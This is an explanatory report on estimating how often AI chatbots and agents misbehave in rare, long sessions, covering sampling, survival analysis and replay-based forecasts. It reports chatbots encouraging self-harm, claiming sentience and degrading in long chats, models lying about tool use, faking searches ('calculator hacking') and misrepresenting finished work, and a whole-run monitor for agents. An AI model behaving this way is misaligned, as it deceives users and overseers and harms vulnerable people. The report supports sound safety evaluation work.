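# Estimating How Often AI Systems Misbehave in Rare, Long Interactions

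## What is being estimated, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

Chatbots and AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions such as running code or sending messages) sometimes behave in ways their developers tried to prevent. Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often this will happen. Developers can estimate the rate of common failures by running the model on a sample of ordinary requests and counting the failures. This works poorly for failures that occur mainly in long sessions, where a session is one continuous conversation or an agent's run on one task. In a public statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards in its chatbot, ChatGPT, can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly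 points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later reported that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI had designed those conversations to resemble high-risk situations, so the percentages describe how an update changed behavior in hard cases. The number of real conversations that go wrong also depends on how often such cases come up. The same difficulty arises with agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model that pre-release tests had not captured and that appeared during limited internal use.

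### Rates and target distributions

The misbehavior rate is the share of sessions, turns or users in which a defined failure occurs. A turn is one user message with the model's reply, or one step of an agent's run. The rate is defined over a target distribution, usually real use after release. Evaluators can't sample that use before release, so they substitute recent logs, and the logs they choose determine which kinds of use the estimate covers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, forecasts failures per 100,000 ChatGPT turns using traffic from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. The main forecasts exclude business accounts, conversations with file attachments and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They therefore apply only to the remaining chat traffic and are little guide to failure rates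 in agent runs that last several hours.

Rates per turn, per session and per user answer different questions. A team that must review bad replies needs the rate per turn, a customer deciding whether to hand over a task needs the rate per session, and a public health official would ask how many people the failure reaches. No fixed factor converts one into another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages, a ratio of seven. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five. (These are signs in what users write, not failures of the model, but the problem of units is the same.)

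Sometimes the available data determine the unit of analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company cannot reliably tell which requests from customers' programs belong to the same session. The company instead sampled individual tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file. The paper warns that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row.

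### How a small group of sessions can dominate the rate

Suppose an evaluator divides the target distribution into strata, groups of sessions that can be sampled separately. If stratum *s* makes up a share *w*ₛ of all sessions and fails at rate *p*ₛ, the overall rate per session is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … = Σ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ

An invented example with two strata shows what follows from this.

| Stratum | Share of sessions | Failure rate | Failures per million sessions |
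|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 turns | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 turns or fewer | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |
| All sessions | 100% | about 1.1 in 100,000 | 10.99 |

About 91% of the failures here happen in long sessions. A test set that contained only the shorter sessions would give a rate of 1 in a million, which is too low by a factor of eleven. The overall rate also depends on how people use the model. If the share of long sessions rose from 1% to 2%, the rate would nearly double even if the model stayed the same.

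The choice of unit matters just as much. If the long sessions average 200 turns and the others four, and each failed session contains one bad turn, then a million sessions contain about six million turns, a third of them in long sessions, and the rate is about 1.8 bad turns per million. Someone who has 100 sessions a year in the usual mix has roughly a 0.1% chance of encountering the failure that year, but the chance is nearly 10% if all 100 sessions run past 100 turns.

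The 1% is made up, but real traffic is similarly lopsided. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them, has a mean of 2.52 turns per conversation, and 3.7% of its conversations exceed ten turns. *ShareChat* (2025), which contains 142,808 publicly shared conversations, has a mean of 4.62 turns and a median of 2. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed parts of both collections, counting each answer and the user's next message as a pair. For Google's Gemini, they found a median of three pairs and a mean of 11.2, which suggests that a few very long conversations raised the mean. Customer service chats vary less in length. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a median of three user turns and a 95th percentile of ten in production traffic.

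The lengths of time that agents work are similarly skewed. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the 99.9th percentile had passed 45 minutes, so a random sample of 1,000 of these stretches of work would include about one that long.

Safety tests tend to be even shorter. Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that evaluators often send a single harmful prompt and that multi-turn tests usually stay short. They saw safe responses become less common over conversations of up to 101 turns with a persistent adversary.

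### Plain sampling and the rule of three

The simplest way to estimate a rate is plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling. The evaluator draws *N* sessions at random from the target distribution, counts the *k* sessions that contain the failure, and reports *k*/*N*. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate *p*. But it can vary widely from one repetition to the next. Its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), and dividing by *p* gives a relative error of about 1/√(*Np*) when *p* is small.

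Since *Np* is the expected number of failures in the sample, precision depends on how many failures turn up, regardless of how many sessions the evaluator runs. Ten expected failures give a relative error of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives a figure of around a million samples for reliably estimating an event with probability 1 in 100,000. In the invented example, a relative error of 10% would take about nine million sessions.

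A more ordinary test might use 10,000 sessions. About 100 of them would exceed 100 turns, and those long sessions fail at a rate of one per 1,000. The expected number of failures in the whole test is 0.11, and the chance of seeing none is about 90%, in which case the estimated rate *k*/*N* is zero. If any failures occur, there is nearly always just one, and *k*/*N* is then 1 in 10,000, nine times the true rate.

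An interval shows the uncertainty better than a single estimate does. The upper end of the exact 95% binomial interval for *k* failures in *N* independent sessions is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would occur 2.5% of the time. One failure in 10,000 sessions gives a range from about 2.5 to 560 failures per million sessions, a spread of more than 200-fold.

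With no failures the lower end is zero, and it is common to put the whole 5% at the upper end. The limit is then the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication. They credited the formula to Hanley and restricted it to samples above 30. For the clean test of 10,000 sessions, the limit is 3 in 10,000, about 27 times the true rate. This limit is valid, but a clean test of the same size would give the same limit for a model a thousand times safer.

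Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They asked two versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. One version had extra training meant to make insecure code rarer. Two thousand samples from each version typically contained no failures, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand samples in total to show that it had.

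Larger samples lower the limit, but by less than the rule of three suggests if the evaluator does not know what to look for. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 samples for new kinds of misbehavior. By the rule of three, finding none would rule out rates above roughly 4 in a million. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, the threshold rises to about 3 in 100,000. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

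Even very low failure rates matter because AI systems are used so heavily. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen thousands of times a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* about outputs so unlikely that testers will almost never observe them.

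These formulas assume independent draws. Turns from one session share a history, so 10,000 turns taken from 50 sessions can carry much less information than 10,000 turns that each come from a different session. The formulas also assume that the judge, the person or model that decides whether a session contains a failure, can recognize one. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5 model as judge and had it label only the last reply in each conversation.

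The rarer the failure, the more a judge's mistakes distort the measured rate. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the judge in the invented example catches every real failure and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. Among 100,000 sessions, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and about one real failure, making the measured rate about 90 times too high.

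### Rare sessions, rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because the kind of session is rare, because the user's input is rare, or because the model's random output is rare. Plain sampling does not distinguish between these causes, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

When long sessions are rare, as in the invented example, the evaluator can test more of them and weight the result by their true share of use. Ten thousand long sessions would contain about ten failures.

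A rare input is a particular request or combination of details that triggers the failure, possibly in the first message. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues gave three models grade-school mathematics problems built from adjustable templates and found that a small subset of inputs accounted for most failures. They learned which inputs were prone to failure and sampled those more often, which required up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling.

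Rare outputs arise because a language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For any one of those requests, the chance that a single answer is harmful may still be as low as 1 in 10,000.

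Let *q*(*h*) be the probability that the model's next response fails after prefix *h*, the part of the session that has already happened. The failure rate per turn is the average of *q*(*h*) over all prefixes in the target distribution. An average of 1 in 100,000 could mean that one prefix in 100,000 always leads to failure, or that every prefix leads to failure with probability 1 in 100,000. Generating one response to each of a million different prefixes would produce about ten failures in either case. Generating a million responses to one randomly chosen prefix would produce about ten failures if the risk is spread evenly, and almost certainly none if it is concentrated. An evaluator who already has a failed session can check for concentrated risk by regenerating the response many times from the same prefix. If the failure recurs often, it was rare because the prefix was rare.

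The distinction is less clear in long sessions, because by turn 150 the prefix contains 149 earlier replies, each partly random, and the user's reactions to them. One unusual reply at turn 20 can lead to inputs that would otherwise almost never occur. Kim, Angell, Reichherzer, Liu, Dorman and their respective colleagues all experimented on single responses, so they did not test how well their methods work when earlier replies shape later inputs. Besides plain sampling, evaluators can replay logged conversations with a new model, oversample risky sessions, use importance sampling or splitting, extrapolate from milder failures, or use adversarial and simulated conversations.

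## Does misbehavior become more likely as a session grows longer?

Long sessions contain more turns, and therefore more chances to fail. The risk on each turn may also rise as the history builds up, or the people and tasks that produce long sessions may be riskier to begin with. Suppose a developer asks users to start a new conversation every 20 turns. If extra turns alone explain the extra failures, the total number of failures will stay the same, spread over more conversations. If the long history causes them, the total will fall. If they come from vulnerable users or difficult tasks, the risk will remain the same when those users continue their tasks in new conversations.

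### More turns or riskier turns

The hazard at turn *t*, written *h*ₜ, is the probability that the first failure comes at that turn, if none has come before. If the hazard has the same value *h* at every turn, a session of *n* turns escapes failure with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With *h* = 1 in 100,000, a 200-turn session has about a 0.2% chance of failing, and a four-turn session has a 0.004% chance. The longer session is 50 times as likely to fail even though the model is equally reliable on every turn. In the previous section's invented example, the long sessions also averaged 200 turns and the others four, but the long ones failed 1,000 times as often. The extra turns account for a factor of 50, and the remaining factor of 20 would have to come from a rising hazard or a difference in users and tasks.

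When the hazard changes from turn to turn, the probability of reaching the end of turn *n* without a failure is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

Suppose the hazard is 1 in 10 million on the first turn and grows by that amount each turn, reaching 1 in 50,000 at turn 200. The chance of a failure within 200 turns is again about 0.2%, but the chance within the first 20 turns is only about 1 in 48,000. A developer who tested 20-turn sessions and assumed a constant hazard would forecast about 0.02% for 200 turns, a tenth of the true figure.

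The share of all turns that contain a failure is a poor substitute for the hazard, because failures can cluster in a few sessions. The same problem arises when extreme turns depend on each other.

### How selection imitates a rising hazard

Suppose 1% of sessions come from users in distress, last 200 turns and have a constant hazard of 100 in a million per turn. The other 99% last ten turns, with a constant hazard of 1 in a million per turn. At turn 5, the average hazard across sessions is about 2 in a million. At turn 150, only the distressed users' sessions are still running, so the average is 100 in a million. A graph of the failure rate by turn would show a fifty-fold rise, although no session became riskier as it went on.

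Selection can also push the average failure rate down. If the sessions most likely to fail do so early, the remaining sessions are less likely to fail, and the model seems to improve with time.

People supervise AI agents in different ways. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users. A higher failure rate in long agent runs could therefore reflect harder work and looser supervision.

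An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by regenerating the same reply with a shortened history. The evaluator takes a late message from a real session, has the model answer it once with the full history and once with only the last few turns, and repeats this over many sessions. The user and the message stay the same, so a difference in failure rates must come from the history. Either the content of the history or its length could cause the difference, and replacing the early turns with unrelated text of the same length would help to separate the two. Developers could also invite a random half of live users to start a new session after a set number of turns, then compare failures per user between the two halves. Among the studies described here, only one used shortened histories from real conversations, and none randomized when real sessions ended.

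### Estimating the hazard from session records

Most sessions end without a failure, and they end at different turns. Statisticians call a session censored when observation stops before any failure has occurred. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses such sessions for as long as they last. Let *n*ₜ be the number of sessions still running without a failure when turn *t* begins, and *d*ₜ the number whose first failure comes at that turn. The estimated probability of surviving past turn *t* is

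*Ŝ*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁)(1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) … (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

If one session fails at turn 5, when 1,000 are running, and another fails at turn 80, when 50 remain, then *Ŝ*(80) = 0.999 × 0.98 = 0.979. By this estimate, about 2.1% of sessions would fail by turn 80 if all of them went on that long. The share of sessions that failed is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. The 0.2% is the right estimate of the misbehavior rate per session in present use, because early endings are part of that use. The 2.1% is useful for forecasting what would happen if people held longer sessions. It is far less certain, because it depends almost entirely on one failure among 50 sessions, for which the exact 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%.

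Discrete-time hazard regression adds explanatory variables. The analyst creates one row of data for each turn of each session, up to the first failure or the end, and marks the row 1 if the failure came there and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on these rows fits the equation

log(*h*ᵢₜ/(1 − *h*ᵢₜ)) = *α*ₜ + *β* · *x*ᵢ

Here *α*ₜ describes how risk varies with the turn number, and *x*ᵢ holds facts about session *i*, such as the kind of task. Raising a variable in *x*ᵢ by one unit multiplies the odds of failure by *e* to the power of its coefficient, which for a rare failure is nearly the same as multiplying the hazard by that amount. The analyst can then check whether the hazard still rises with the turn number among similar users and tasks, though the model cannot adjust for unrecorded differences. When failures are rare, most turns contain none, so the analyst has to replace the separate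 *α*ₜ values with a smooth curve.

### Two studies of consistency

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with one of 700 exam-style questions. If the model answered correctly, they used up to eight follow-ups to try to talk it out of the answer, for example by misleading it or appealing to expert opinion. They modeled the number of turns until the model first gave an answer inconsistent with its original one. A large change in meaning from one prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard of inconsistency. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7 per unit of their measure of that change.

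They also found that greater total change over a conversation seemed to lower the risk of failure, and concluded that models adapt. Survivor selection could produce the same pattern, because conversations stop accumulating change once they fail. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile with adaptation. It reports a median survival of only 4.2 rounds for conversations in the top quarter of accumulated change, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones.

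In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. Eight models took the child's role in 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. The models gave in before the end in 17.6% of runs, including 6.2% at the first step. This implies that in runs still going after the first step, the risk of giving in averaged about 0.7% per step, so in the pooled data the risk fell after the start.

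The pooled figure combines models and roles that behaved very differently. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to fail early, and Llama-3.1-8B had both an early and a late peak. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in by 8.65. Some of the fall after the first step may therefore have occurred because the combinations of model and role most likely to give in had already dropped out.

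Both studies measure consistency, and neither involved real users. A failure such as eating an imaginary marshmallow is harmless. The failures were also common. In Li and colleagues' held-out set, 88 of 140 conversations failed within eight rounds, an average hazard of about 12% per round. The methods carry over to rare misbehavior in long sessions, but the hazards and how they change over a session may not.

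### When users leave because of the model

Kaplan–Meier curves and hazard regressions assume that censored sessions, had they continued, would have had the same hazard as comparable sessions that did continue. A limit on session length fixed in advance satisfies this assumption. Both consistency studies had such a limit, one at eight rounds and the other at 20 steps, so they provide no data on later turns.

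Real users end sessions for reasons connected with the model's behavior, which can bias estimates of the hazard, the chance of misbehavior at the next turn. Suppose 1,000 sessions reach turn 50. In 900 of them nothing has gone wrong, and the hazard is 0.1%. The other 100 have begun to go wrong, and their hazard is 5%. If everyone stayed, the expected hazard across all 1,000 sessions would be 0.59%. If users left 80 of the 100 sessions that were going wrong, the expected hazard among the remaining sessions would be 0.21%, just over a third of that figure. If users instead left 800 of the 900 sessions that were going well, it would be 2.55%, more than four times that figure. A larger sample would make either estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

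*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen et al., 2025) tests instruction-following with a simulated user who ends the conversation after three failures in a row, so session length depends on the model's performance. Conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average with GPT-5 and 7.9 with Mistral Large 3. Simulated users have biases, but if real users behave at all similarly, a more reliable model will have longer sessions than those in its predecessor's logs.

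Anthropic classified 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue on their own in 7%. An interruption doesn't always end the session, but when it does, stopping because of a problem with the agent would bias a survival curve in the opposite direction from stopping because the user had enough help.

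Analysts can give more weight to the remaining sessions that resemble those that ended, but this works only if the logs record what made people leave. Otherwise they can report a range, with a low end that assumes none of the ended sessions would have failed and a high end that assumes all of them would have. When failures are rare and many people leave, that range is usually too wide to be useful. Estimating the share of sessions that fail in actual use doesn't require assumptions about how the ended sessions would have continued, provided that someone notices the failures.

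Failures can be harder to notice in long sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding-agent sessions and counted a problem only if the developer objected in the chat. They therefore missed problems when a developer discarded the work without objecting. To keep transcripts manageable, the researchers also shortened long agent turns before a language model searched for problems, allowing 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. If this hid some problems, long sessions would look safer than they were.

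### Evidence on harmful behavior

The studies of harmful behavior are more relevant to the question, but their users are unusual. Salmani and Lewis attribute the decline in safe responses over their 101-turn conversations to the adversary's persistence, and they do not claim to have isolated the effect of length. Few ordinary users who reach turn 101 have spent the previous hundred turns pressing for something harmful.

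*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the mean was about 82, so much of the material came from a few very long ones. A language model labeled each message for 28 behaviors. On a test sample, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

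After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, long conversations may lead to them, or certain users may seek both. The regression does little to separate these explanations because it adjusts for a message's position as a fraction of the conversation's total length, so it largely compares messages in long conversations with messages in short ones.

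Either way, session length and the chatbot's behavior are not independent, so a survival curve that treated the ends of these conversations as ordinary censoring would be unreliable. The users took part because something had gone wrong, so the data also can't support any estimate for the general population. In this sample, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The most serious failures were too few to break down by session length. The logs contain 69 confirmed messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about a tenth of those cases.

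The shortened-history test appears in *DelusionEval*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The team took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 such users, with 12,591 messages in all. For every user message, the model under test received the real transcript up to that point and wrote one reply, which a second model graded. The next test went back to the original transcript, so the new reply never influenced what followed. To study length, the team then added earlier messages from the same conversation and regenerated the replies.

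When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. With 350 additional messages, that rate rose to 41.1%. By a regression estimate, each 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendship-like behavior by about 6, and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about 4. The regression controlled for the share of earlier replies that showed the same behavior, so the model's copying of past examples does not explain the whole effect.

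Some of the gap between 30.0% and 41.1% may still reflect which conversations grew long. The 30.0% matches the result for all the self-harm stretches, while the 41.1% can come only from those with at least 350 earlier messages. Moore and colleagues removed this difference for delusional behavior and for discouraging violence by repeating the analysis on a constant set of stretches. Despite the possible selection effect, their results are the most direct evidence so far that a longer history can itself make harmful replies more common.

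That evidence concerns frequent failures in conversations chosen because they contained the behavior. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behavior, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had picked harmful conversations. Extra history had no detectable effect on how often replies actively facilitated harm. In the main test, none of GPT-5.4's replies facilitated self-harm and 0.7% facilitated violence, but the test drew on only 21 stretches of conversation for self-harm and 28 for violence. A test that small could miss a large relative increase in such a rare failure.

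Developers have reported less about length. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an updated model had improved on an earlier one in long test conversations, but it did not compare long conversations with short ones or give the underlying rates or number of turns. The announcement also describes risks that emerge only across separate conversations. To address them, OpenAI introduced short safety notes that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones, and reported improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. A hazard model that resets to zero with each new conversation would miss such cases.

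OpenAI's account of its long-running model supports two of the explanations, though the company published no failure rates by run length. OpenAI notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which is the effect of more turns. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer, which suggests a rising hazard. OpenAI paused internal access because of the model's failures, then restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole run. It added the monitor because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. To decide when such a failure occurred, the evaluator needs a rule, such as choosing the first turn at which a judge who has read everything so far would call it a failure.

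### How many long sessions are there?

An average leaves out most of what an evaluator needs to know about session length. In Biswas and Lin's data, ShareChat conversations with ChatGPT have a mean of 7.5 exchanges and a median of three. Those with Grok have a mean of 6.2 and a median of three, and those with the search assistant Perplexity have a mean of 1.6 and a median of one. Biswas and Lin give no percentiles for the longest conversations because the summary they worked from did not contain them. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and found that nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, have fewer than 1,000. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) covers 3.97 million search sessions by AI agents. Almost half contain a single query, and 90% of the rest contain ten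 or fewer.

Coding agents produce longer sessions. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, largely from their own research work.

| Per session | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | 1 | 18 | 137 |
| Tool calls | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |

The top 1% is about 43 sessions. If none of them contained a given failure, the 95% upper limit on its rate in sessions of that length would still be about 7%.

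Datasets also measure session length in different units. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding-agent sessions with 2.69 million "transcript turns". These turns are log entries, and a session averages 460 of them, of which only about 61 are tool calls. Tang and colleagues, whose data include most of the same collection, counted user messages instead and found medians from one to eight per session, depending on the agent. An evaluator setting *n* in the formula for repeated chances can't use these counts interchangeably.

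The number of turns also doesn't always show how much history the model can see. When a session approached the model's context limit, the coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' data replaced the earlier history with a summary. This happened in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 summaries. If accumulated history drives the hazard, the hazard might fall after each summary, or rise if the summary omitted an instruction. The studies above did not test this.

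Evaluators could fill the gap by running long sessions themselves, but long sessions can be expensive. At list prices, the median session in Zhu and colleagues' data cost $0.61 and the 99th percentile cost $178. Ten thousand sessions would cost about $6,100 at the median price and $1.8 million at the 99th-percentile price.

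## How well does replaying real conversations with a new model predict its misbehavior rate?

Running long sessions from scratch is expensive, but developers already have many of them in their logs. They can cut off a logged conversation just after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. Testing the model at turn 200 then takes only one new reply, because the log supplies everything before it. Williams and colleagues used this method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real conversations after release.

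### From logged message to forecast

The evaluators draw user turns uniformly at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including the selected user message, discard the rest, and have the new model reply in an environment that resembles ChatGPT. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, which the evaluators can add to their list. They then finalize the grading instructions for each kind. A judge model grades the new replies, and the share that fails is the forecast. After release, the same judge applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real replies.

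Here, *r*(X → Y) is the failure rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic, and *r*(X) is X's failure rate per turn once people are using it. The forecast uses *r*(X → Y) as an estimate of *r*(X). This works if X behaves in the replay as it will in ChatGPT, and if the prefixes in Y's traffic resemble those that X will receive.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. The team forecast failure rates for each of the last three models using prefixes from conversations with its predecessor. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. Across the three releases, this gave 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates.

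The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main analysis uses the revised forecasts.

### How close the forecasts came

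Across the 60 pairs, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, where the error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 turns, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are always much more common than others. ChatGPT models fabricate facts hundreds of times per 100,000 turns and produce extremist content only a few times. Any forecast that ranks the categories roughly correctly will correlate strongly with the observed rates. In the published figures for 20 categories, GPT-5.4's observed rates have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 with the observed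 rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test against this simple alternative, which assumes that each rate stays the same from one model to the next. If the judge finds *K* failures in *N* real turns, a forecast *p* receives the score

*L*(*p*) = −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*))/*N*

A forecast gets a lower, and therefore better, score when it gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence of an overall gain (*p* = 0.66). In an earlier version of the analysis, the simulation had scored better in 12 categories, with a *p*-value of 0.20. The team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, which had made the alternative look worse than it was.

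Some of the individual forecasts show why the overall result was so even.

| Failures per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

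The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of three. The forecast's error is too large to be due to chance. Its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to roughly three failures in about 200,000 conversations, and the 95% interval for three failures is about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, far below the actual rate.

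The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. It also predicted the direction of large changes better than a set of adversarially selected prompts did. Developers most need to know about large changes, but before release they can't tell whether a forecast of a large rise reflects a real rise or an error in the simulation.

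The audit for unfamiliar misbehavior has been tested on one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran the audit retrospectively on a simulation of that release and found the behavior. They treat this as limited evidence because calculator hacking was fairly common at the time.

### Unrealistic replay and shifted prefixes

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could replay GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. This made it possible to divide the forecast's error into two parts:

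*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4)/*r*(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the change in traffic by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed replies on old and new prefixes. The second measures how unrealistic the replay is by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed replies with its real ones on the same kind of traffic. The two can partly cancel, for example if the replay makes a failure look rarer while the old prefixes make it look more common.

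Unrealistic replay caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since corrected.

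Later results suggest that the replay has improved. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 and compared the result with the real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior such as misrepresenting finished work. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be sampling noise, but several for misaligned behavior were too large for that. Because of the changes to the software, OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release.

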